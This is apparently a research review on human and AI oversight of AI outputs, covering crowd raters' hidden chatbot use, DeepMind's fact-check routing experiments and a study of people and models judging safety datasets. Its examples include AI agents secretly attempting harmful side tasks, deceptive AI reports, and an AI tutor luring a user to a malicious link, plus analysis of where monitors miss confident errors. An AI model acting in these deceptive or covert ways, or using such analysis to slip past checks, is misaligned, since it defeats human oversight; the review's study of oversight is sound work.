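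The pair beats the model only on the 9 questions that the person knew and the model got wrong. If a newer model gets 95 right, including 29 of the person's 30, the pair gets 96, a gain of one. The person accepts the model's other four mistakes because they are on questions the person can't answer. The strategy therefore adds less as models learn more of what people know, and it provides no check on questions beyond the person's knowledge, which are the ones amplified oversight is meant for.

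The reanalysis is less informative about Bowman and colleagues' other task, which gave participants five minutes to answer questions about long stories. People with the assistant did better on this task too, but the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy. Participants didn't have time to read the full stories, so they could rarely have known the answers already. People and models may have contributed different skills.

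Before their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried the chat format on questions people were unlikely to know the answers to. They gave 192 people four questions each and an assistant based on GPT-3.5. On its own, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants couldn't search the web. Those who only chatted with the assistant got 69% right, significantly below the model's 75%.

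Others first read the model's arguments for both possible answers and got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model. They did better than the chat-only group when the model was wrong, though this comparison was not planned in advance. ("Debate protocols for a judge with systematic errors" covers more developed versions of this idea.)

Across both groups, participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 mistakes, but they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or deceived people competently.

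Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing proposed oversight methods with a baseline in which people simply see the model's best answer and its argument for it. Many earlier experiments had an AI adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always trusts such an adviser is right only 50% of the time, which makes it easy for another method to look better. Trusting a model that is right 75% of the time is much harder to beat, and trusting a more accurate model would be harder still. It also matters how people do on the questions the model gets wrong, because someone can score well overall by trusting the model without checking its answers.

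### Raters who secretly use language models

Raters can also lose their independence by asking a chatbot to do their work. The developer then pays for a human judgement but unknowingly receives one from a chatbot, possibly the same model already being used as a judge.

Suppose a model judge and a rater are each wrong on 20% of items, with independent errors. If the rater instead copies the judge on a random third of the items, both are wrong on 9.3% of items rather than 4%. The phi coefficient between their errors rises from zero to one third, which equals the share of items the rater copied.

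Copying harms a panel less, because two raters won't always copy on the same items. If each of nine raters copies a random third of their verdicts from the same model, their errors correlate at 0.11 and the panel is equivalent to 4.8 independent raters. If they copy 84%, the correlation is 0.70 and the panel is equivalent to only 1.4.

The first measurements found that crowd workers used chatbots heavily, but on a task that suited chatbots. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers in June 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier project. It flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries (33–46%), depending on how strict the threshold was. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting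 anything, which is reassuring, but the sample was tiny.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated that about a third had used a language model (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). In a follow-up, asking people directly not to use one and showing the text as an image cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. The summaries that the classifier flagged kept more of the key information than the others but were much more alike. They could therefore score better on a quality check while making the data less varied.

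Later figures for suspected or admitted AI use depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 participants on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for copying and pasting in suspicious ways or admitting they had used AI.

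The Mechanical Turk figure may overstate the use of language models, since careless participants might have claimed to use AI without doing so. Of the flagged participants, 67% correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots found easy, compared with 91% of the others. Some of them may have used a chatbot for the written answers but clicked through the rest at random, and random clicks make the data worse without reproducing a model's errors.

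When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still appeared to use a language model. Irrelevant or one-word answers also became common, with 29.4% of the group giving them.

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which used the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of submissions, and that share did not measurably rise over the period.

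That is much lower than the earlier estimates, largely because most studies don't ask people to summarise scientific papers. It could still be too low, since three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services, and the researchers couldn't observe that use. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user.

An average of 1% can hide a serious problem in a particular study, because 21 of the 408 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A small panel that included one of them could be badly affected. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other fixed-format answers. Evaluators usually give their verdicts in these formats, but Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended text. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues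 could confirm both that the instructions had banned AI and that the researcher had made a payment decision.

Crowd workers' use of language models can also affect research that evaluates models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. 58 of the researchers had done so to evaluate model output. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed language-model use in their data, most often from the writing style or from suspiciously fast work. Six of those 44 had kept such answers without any special treatment.

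*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for copying in the pattern of agreement between raters, because a click on "answer A" has no writing style to analyze. The developer has a language model label the same items and groups them by the model's label. Within each group, the developer compares how often two raters agree on the same item with how often one rater's verdict on an item matches the other's verdict on a different item.

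Suppose the model labels 100 chatbot answers "harmful". Two raters who copied the model would agree 100% of the time, whether their verdicts were compared on the same answer or on different answers, so they would score zero. Two raters who read the answers might each call 70 of them harmful and agree on 80. If their verdicts on different answers are unrelated, those would match about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Their score would then be 80 − 58 = 22 points, which reflects information that the model's labels did not contain.

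In tests with simulated cheaters on real datasets, the method was more robust than the alternatives. It works best when the developer's model is the one the raters used, and it can miss people who form their own view and then mix it with a chatbot's. It also can't distinguish copying from honest agreement, so a careful rater who reached the model's verdict on every item would also score zero.

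## Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments: dividing the work between people and AI

People who see an AI's answer before checking it can repeat its mistakes. Routing can avoid this by sending each item to either a person or an AI, whichever is more likely to judge it correctly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing in *Human-AI Complementarity*, then looked for AI help that would improve people's verdicts on the items sent to them.

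### The task and the AI checker

Each item was one sentence from a reply that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave a real user in late 2023 or early 2024. Raters judged whether the sentence was accurate. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that fact-checking is already hard for people but has more objective answers than questions about quality or preference.

Each of the 1,918 reference labels was the majority judgment of three trained fact-checkers on a sentence. The raters were Prolific workers whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and they could search the web. In the first experiment, 475 of them worked without AI help and gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

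The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for support and contradictions.
3. Select word-for-word quotations as evidence.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Call the sentence accurate only if every claim is.

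For example, a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C makes two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what people need. The checker might quote a health site that gives the daily requirement as 40 mg and a food database that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries.

The checker did this 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining attempts that gave that verdict became the confidence score. If 20 of 33 attempts produced the verdict "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Since there were only two possible verdicts, the score could not fall below 0.5. Answers with higher scores were more often correct.

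### Sending the uncertain items to people

The routing rule keeps the AI's verdict when the confidence score is above 0.62 and otherwise replaces it with the majority verdict of the human raters. This sent 280 sentences to people.

| | AI | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 sent to people | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 (calculated from the rows above) | about 92% | about 82% |

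People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences where it was unsure. As with a cascade, the gain comes only from the items where the verdict can change. People judged 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. They corrected about 30 more wrong verdicts than they introduced.

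The gain would have been larger if people had not also struggled with the sentences that were difficult for the AI. If they had been right on 80.6% of the 280, as they were overall, routing would have added 2.9 points. The cascade from Jev to Gemini lost some of its potential gain in the same way. Routing to people still helped because their accuracy fell much less than the AI's as the AI's confidence dropped.

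### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with these sentences, even though it was worse at judging them. They ran ten conditions with separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the AI's report, such as the search results, the selected quotations (always with the search results), the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence score. One group saw a "debate" made up of two full reports supporting opposite verdicts.

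The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

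Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce it when the AI was wrong.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters even more when the AI was right, but led them to rely on it too much when it was wrong. The 45% in the table, which is estimated from the other figures in its row, means that raters with the fullest explanation did worse than chance on sentences the AI got wrong. The reports included several warnings that they could be misleading, but these evidently didn't prevent the over-reliance.

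Seeing the AI's full report, with its reasoning and verdict, made raters much more likely to repeat its mistakes, which defeats the purpose of sending them the sentences. Overall accuracy hides most of this. These raters scored 2.5 points higher than raters without help, so a developer who looked only at the average might have concluded that the report was mildly useful.

A verdict with a confidence score also caused statistically significant over-reliance, even without reasoning. A verdict alone did not, but this does not show that it is safe, because the estimated harm in one of the conditions that missed significance was almost as large as with a verdict and a confidence score.

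The debate result is weak evidence about debate in general. Raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition and may have ignored it. The AI also had no training in arguing for both sides.

Quotations may have worked better because a quotation can be correct and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, which gives the rater a chance to draw the right one. But the experiment classified each report only by its final verdict, so it can't show how often this happened. The program that checked the AI's reports guaranteed only that the quotations were real, so the AI could still have chosen a one-sided selection.

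The evidence for quotations is also weaker than it looks in the table. The overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If none of the nine forms of help had an effect, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be 37%. Quotations were not significantly better than most of the other forms of help. When the AI was wrong, the difference between 64.0% and 61.5% was also consistent with a loss of about five points.

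Another experiment supports the value of evidence, though it measured something slightly different. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowd workers decide whether to rely on an AI's fact-check or ask for more research. The workers could open the source documents within the task, and overwhelmingly named these as the most useful information. Easy access probably matters, since people opened linked sources only 22–28% of the time in an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite.

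Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that study, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). This result doesn't necessarily conflict with DeepMind's, because the comparison groups were different. Warren and colleagues showed everyone the AI's verdict and certainty, with or without an explanation. DeepMind compared assisted raters with people who had seen nothing from the AI. It's quite possible that seeing the verdict causes much of the over-reliance and an explanation adds little.

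Paying for accuracy did not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. Among raters without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on the AI just as before.

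### How much the evidence added

To combine evidence with routing, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority verdict was right on 84.5%. With these majority verdicts and the same threshold, accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted people and 87.7% for the AI alone.

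Voting improved accuracy a lot here, although the raters still shared some errors. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

The two-point improvement over unassisted routing probably overstates the effect of the evidence. The unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, while the assisted ones came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before, so the assisted raters may have had more practice. Every round also drew on the same sentences, so some raters could have seen a sentence before.

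The ten-condition experiment gives a fairer comparison because its groups worked at about the same time and did not overlap. In it, evidence improved individual accuracy by 6 points. A 6-point gain on 14.6% of the sentences is a gain of 0.9 points over the full set, a little under half of the reported improvement. Majority votes might have increased the gain, but the experiment collected too few ratings per sentence to test this.

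Evidence also takes time to read. Every form of help slowed the raters down, and search results alone slowed them most. The experiments did not compare the accuracy gained from evidence with the gain from spending the same money on extra unassisted ratings, which a developer with a fixed budget would want to know.

### Practised raters gained nothing from the evidence

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience with this task and similar ones for other teams. Unassisted individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted raters were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the ten-condition experiment.

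| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| AI only | 87.7% |
| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Extra round, with search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Later round, no help | 90.3% |
| Later round, with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Later round, with reasoning and verdict added | 89.3% |
| Later round, with confidence score added too | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full report with its confidence score reduced individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Even those raters were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60.5%, so routing still helped.

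Practice is a natural explanation for the change, but weaker raters may also have dropped out, or better ones may have joined. The researchers compared whole rounds and did not report how individual raters improved. The improvement also looks smaller for majority votes. The majority was right on 85.8% of all the sentences in the later round, but the paper gives two figures for the first round, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. If the higher figure is correct, experience reduced random slips more than it changed what the group could work out together.

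Either way, an experiment with new raters can give misleading advice about experienced ones. A developer who started showing raters evidence because of the 91.3% result, then kept the same raters for months, might pay for slower work that is no more accurate. It would be sensible to keep a small unassisted group alongside the assisted one and compare them regularly.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

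Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it gave one of the highest accuracies on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result, so the reported gain includes some luck. They acknowledge this as a key limitation.

Two things suggest that the gain was not all luck. Many thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the result did not depend on finding one exact value. The rule also worked in the later round, where routing to unassisted raters at the same threshold gave 90.3%. But that round used new human ratings of the same sentences, with the same AI verdicts, so it could not show whether 0.62 would suit new sentences or a different AI.

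In a follow-up that Jain also led, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the rest, which covered factual questions, reasoning, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more items, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

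The main obstacle in the follow-up was that people did no better than the AI on items where it was unsure. On 122 test items chosen for low AI confidence, people without help were right 28.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 37.7%. DeepMind's raters could look up a disputed fact, but many of the follow-up's questions needed expert knowledge that most raters lacked. Sending such items to people makes the system worse, however carefully a developer sets the confidence threshold.

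Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. This raised human accuracy on the low-confidence items to 38.3%, almost exactly the AI's own. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The raters were mostly adopting correct answers that the AI already had, so their verdicts added little to its own.

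### Errors the AI makes confidently

Even with a perfect threshold, people would see only the sentences where the AI's confidence is low, so they couldn't correct mistakes it makes with high confidence.

By a rough count from the published figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. About 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people, so no person checked the other 125 or so, more than half of the total. After routing with evidence, these unchecked errors made up about three-quarters of those that remained. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, the system would have reached only 93.5% accuracy.

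Repeated sampling can't reliably find such errors, because it only detects disagreement between attempts. If the checker sometimes misses a crucial web page, its 50 attempts will disagree and the score will fall. But if it misreads the page the same way every time, all 50 will agree on the wrong verdict. The same distinction between random and systematic error applies to a panel of raters, except that here the repeated attempts come from one model.

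*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) points to the same weakness. It found that agreement between a model's samples is unreliable as a confidence score on its own. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed, according to Althoubi's summary in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). The exact figure is uncertain because students submitted the runs separately and the model versions were not recorded.

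Althoubi's own experiment suggests that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared each Qwen3 model's answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. On a set of maths problems, when the smaller model answered the same problem wrongly twice, the two answers matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so this isn't an argument against using it, but developers should be more careful about treating agreement as proof. The problem was even simpler for DeepMind's checker, which had only two possible verdicts, so any two wrong ones had to match.

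Raising the threshold would send more of the AI's confident errors to people, but also many more of its correct verdicts. On the 1,638 sentences above the threshold, the AI was correct about 92% of the time and people about 82%. If their errors were independent, people would correct the AI on about 6% of these sentences and wrongly overrule it on about 16%. The AI would be wrong in only about a quarter of the disagreements, and in fewer if the errors overlapped. Ordinary raters could flag sentences for a closer look, but a developer would need a better-informed judge to settle the disagreements.

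Experts could at least estimate how common confident errors are by checking a random sample. If they checked 200 of the 1,638 confident verdicts, they would expect to find about 15 mistakes, which is enough for a rough estimate and might reveal a pattern. Showing people evidence without a verdict could also help them on these items, but DeepMind's main experiment on assistance included only sentences with confidence of 0.75 or less. Shi and colleagues, who extended routing to the safety tasks in "People and AI judging eight sets of safety tasks", recommend testing this kind of help on confidently wrong answers.

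## People and AI judging eight sets of safety tasks

DeepMind's routing gain came from a single task, fact-checking. In October 2026 Shi and colleagues published a larger test on work closer to real oversight, such as deciding whether an AI deceived its manager or whether a robot should refuse an order. In it, 416 people judged 3,957 items from eight datasets. They made 35,613 judgements, three per item without AI help and three per item with each of two kinds of AI help.

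### Choosing tasks that models fail

Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty existing benchmarks for realistic oversight tasks with reliable labels and terms that allowed reuse. They also required a screening model to score below 70%, and they rejected datasets most often because the model scored too high. On one test of spotting backdoors hidden in code, the model was right 95.8% of the time, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of its verdicts. The chosen tasks therefore leave people more room to help than oversight tasks in general would.

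Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main AI judge, and Gemini 3 Flash was the second. Newer models now perform better than both. The human verdict on each item was the most common answer among three raters, and the AI verdict was the most common of five attempts. The table covers the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

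| Dataset | What the judge decides | People right | Sonnet right | Only people right | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which of four answers about a culture are true | 71% | 73% | 11% | 0.4 |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should do a task or refuse | 85% | 78% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Attune | Which of two chatbot replies the user preferred | 46% | 53% | 17% | 0.2 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's last message is deceptive | 47% | 47% | 15% | 0.4 |
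| FACTS Search | The answer to a question that needs web searches | 80% | 81% | 10% | 0.3 |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles, such as who is telling the truth | 40% | 49% | 11% | 0.4 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent behaved suspiciously | 61% | 69% | 16% | 0.1 |
| Difference Awareness | Whether law or medicine calls for treating groups differently | 38% | 84% | 7% | −0.1 |

The raters were lay people from Prolific, which probably explains the last row. Lawyers and doctors might have done much better on those questions, though the row covers only 58 items.

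### How far the errors overlap

Across all 3,957 items, people were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were right on 49.8% of items, only the people on 12.7%, only Sonnet on 15.5%, and neither on 22.0%.

| | Observed | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 40.8% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 21.7% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 24.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 13.0% |

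The excess joint error (the gap in the bottom row) is 9.0 percentage points. It reduces the correction opportunity (the "only people right" row) from the 21.7% expected if errors were independent to 12.7%, a loss of about two-fifths.

A perfect chooser, which picks the right verdict whenever either side has it, would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. Some of that possible 12.7-point gain comes from lucky guesses. On Attune and Liar's Bench, which supply about a third of the possible corrections on the test items, neither the people nor Sonnet did clearly better than a coin flip. If two judges flipped coins on yes-or-no questions, a perfect chooser would score 75%, but no real system could get near that, because it couldn't tell which judge was right.

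Phi between people's errors and Sonnet's is 0.39 across all the items, close to the 0.41 for human–model pairs on the test items and well below the 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Some of the human–model overlap arises because certain datasets were hard for everyone, but most of it remains within individual datasets. The excess joint error on the test items is 9.2 points when the datasets are pooled and about 7.5 points when it is calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

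People were also more useful than Gemini as a check on Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate on the test items (64.6% for people and 64.9% for Gemini). People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.1% of all test items, compared with 7.9% for Gemini. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either judge gave it would reach 79.1% accuracy with Sonnet and people, but 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

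The newest models still make mistakes that most people would not. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that the five best models answered 96–98% of 544 easy questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. A second model may not catch such errors. When at least five models failed a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason.

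Faulty labels could make the overlap look larger than it is. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary job while secretly attempting a harmful side task, such as leaking private data. Xu and colleagues also used these transcripts in their nine-dataset follow-up to DeepMind's work. They counted an agent as innocent if it did the ordinary job but failed at the side task, so a person and a model who both noticed a failed attempt would both be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found such a transcript in their own data. Raters agreed with the model that the agent was suspicious, and the transcript did contain the data theft the model described.

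### Different tendencies, not only different knowledge

Many of the disagreements came from Sonnet's tendency to accept tasks. In the SafeAgentBench tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, compared with one in the other direction. For a robot in someone's home, refusing a few more safe tasks is probably better than accepting many more unsafe ones.

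On Liar's Bench, Sonnet was more suspicious than people were. In one group of items, an AI trader bought shares after an insider tip and then reported to its manager. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and the reverse happened with two. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed.

In CulturalBench, the number of answers Sonnet marked true is a simple guide to whether to use its verdict or the human one. Among items that only people or only Sonnet judged correctly, people were right on 96 and Sonnet on 23 when Sonnet marked more than one of the four answers true. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer true, people were right on 20 and Sonnet on 133. Replacing Sonnet's verdict with the human one whenever Sonnet marked several answers true would have raised accuracy by 73 items out of 1,227, or almost 6 points.

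But the rule works largely because 93% of these questions have exactly one true answer. A developer who knew this could tell Sonnet without paying any raters. Similarly, a prompt that asked for more caution on the robot tasks might recover some of the 48 refusals. Shi and colleagues did not test whether better instructions would remove these errors, so it is unclear how many of the corrections require a person.

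### Two kinds of assistance

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of assistance from Xu and colleagues, who had tested them with GPT-5-mini. In that earlier test, the first kind, which showed raters the model's two most likely answers with explanations, helped mainly when the model was right. When the model was wrong, raters still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

The second kind, subtask delegation, splits a question into smaller ones. The model answers the parts it is confident about, a person answers the rest, and the model combines the results. The method suits questions that need a chain of separate facts. On 20 difficult search questions, it raised human accuracy from 45% to 55%, while the model alone scored 30%.

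It failed on all 17 of the difficult deception items, nine of which people had judged correctly without help. In one conversation, an AI gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None of the subtasks covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the raters never considered that question.

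Shi and colleagues changed both methods to avoid these problems:

- Raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, because Xu and colleagues' raters had tended to favour the first one. Sonnet's confidence was hidden.
- For subtask delegation, Gemini had to state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. It answered each subtask several times and used the agreement between attempts as its confidence. Raters could edit the answers it had filled in and reviewed the final result.

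### Assisted people repeated the AI's mistakes

Neither kind of help changed average accuracy much, but both greatly reduced the number of AI errors that people corrected. The table combines published figures with values calculated from them.

| Help given, and the AI compared | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Only people right | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 0.39 |
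| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% | 7.1% | 0.62 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 0.41 |
| Subtasks delegated by Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% | 8.0% | 0.68 |

When a model assisted people, their errors overlapped with that model's about as much as the two models' errors overlapped with each other. A developer who paid for these human judgements would have got evaluations roughly as independent of the assisting model as a second model's.

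The average hides this because it gives more weight to the items the AI gets right. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, where its candidate answers raised human accuracy by 7.3 points. It was wrong on 34.7%, where they lowered it by 16.1 points:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

With a more accurate AI, the average would be even more misleading. If the AI were right on 90% of items and the two effects stayed the same, average human accuracy would rise by 5 points, although people would still lose the same proportion of their corrections.

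Some of the lost corrections involved safety failures. Unassisted people correctly judged unsafe detailed household plans 89.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with delegated subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. The help made people more willing to approve plans, including unsafe ones.

Hiding Sonnet's confidence did not stop people from following its preferred answer. On Liar's Bench, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. One example suggests how the wording might have revealed the ranking. An AI gave a user an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then denied knowing the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet stated plainly that the denial was truthful when explaining "not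 deceptive", but began its case for "deceptive", the correct answer, with "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive".

Subtask delegation often left people with little to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater. On one Attune item, one subtask was to choose the better reply overall, and Gemini had already done it. The assisted raters all chose the same reply as Gemini, whereas the unassisted raters had all chosen the other one.

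Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign raters to the three conditions, so some of the differences could reflect who took part. Only 11 people supplied all 1,920 unassisted judgements on SafeAgentBench, about 175 each, so one unusually careful person could have noticeably affected the result. But a difference in general skill would tend to move accuracy in the same direction whether the AI was right or wrong. Instead, accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, as would happen if raters copied its answers.

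The models that wrote the assistance also had no web search, while the models used for comparison could search on FACTS and CulturalBench. This probably contributed to a 26-point drop on FACTS among people who saw candidate answers. Without FACTS, showing candidate answers would have raised average accuracy by about 1.3 points. But FACTS can account for only a small part of the lost corrections, because Sonnet made relatively few errors there for people to correct.

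Two mistakes in preparing the data nearly changed the conclusions. The unassisted group mistakenly included older ratings, which gave it about seven votes per FACTS question instead of three. The extra votes made assistance look worse than it was. On CulturalBench, the program that parsed the answers rejected unusual formatting, discarding 25.8% of unassisted responses but only 0.08% of those from subtask delegation. This difference accounted for most of subtask delegation's apparent advantage on the dataset. Shi and colleagues corrected both problems, which would be easy to miss in any study comparing assisted and unassisted groups.

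### Why routing recovered so little

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 configurations, which differed in dataset, confidence measure, method of rescaling the confidence, and which people were paired with which model. On average, the combined system scored 0.3 points below the better of its two sources, even though 12.7% of items were available for correction and the researchers chose the best routing rule for each configuration using the test results.

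This is a demanding comparison because a developer would not know in advance whether people or the AI would do better on each dataset. Over the whole test set, the best rule for routing to unassisted people scored 0.9 points higher than Sonnet alone, while perfect routing would have scored 12.1 points higher.

A well-calibrated model can still give a router no useful information. Calibration means answers given with 65% confidence are right 65% of the time. Suppose a model is right on 65 of 100 items and reports 65% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a router cannot use its confidence scores to separate the 35 errors from the correct answers. Routing needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Rescaling can correct a model that is overconfident throughout, but it does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

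In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini's was higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three human raters was higher for the right answer 64% of the time. On the deception items in Xu and colleagues' study, none of the 39 confidence measures did meaningfully better than chance.

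Even if a model's uncertainty predicted its errors, it would not predict whether a person would do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items where no more than three of Sonnet's five attempts agreed. On CulturalBench, these were items where people had an advantage. People were right in 33 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 17. On the reasoning puzzles, the items were just hard questions, and Sonnet was right in 17 disagreements and people in 11.

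Confident errors were also a problem. One rule chose between Sonnet's verdict and the raters' verdict by comparing how consistently each group of answers agreed, and it kept Sonnet's verdict when there was a tie. On unsafe household tasks, all five of Sonnet's attempts gave the same wrong answer in 39 cases that people judged correctly. The raters could at best tie in these cases, so the rule kept all 39 errors. Another rule, fitted to Gemini's results, always chose Gemini's verdict and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

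Shi and colleagues also tried routing items by their content. Xu and colleagues had found that people were better at noticing social manipulation, such as an AI steering a conversation towards getting someone's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links. Shi and colleagues gave a language model rules based on such patterns, and it sent each new item to a person or an AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, accuracy was about one point lower than with the AI alone, but eight datasets are too few to distinguish that from no effect. The earlier patterns came from small numbers of items and may not generalize.

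A more promising approach is to train a model to recognise wrong answers from the question, the reasoning and the answer together. On two sets of deception tasks, such a model ranked a right answer from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, above a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 62% for agreement between five attempts. It can help where repeated sampling fails, because it does not depend on the attempts disagreeing. But routing with it did not consistently beat the better of Qwen and the human raters. On SafeAgentBench it sent 96% of the items to people, which leaves little of the intended cost saving.

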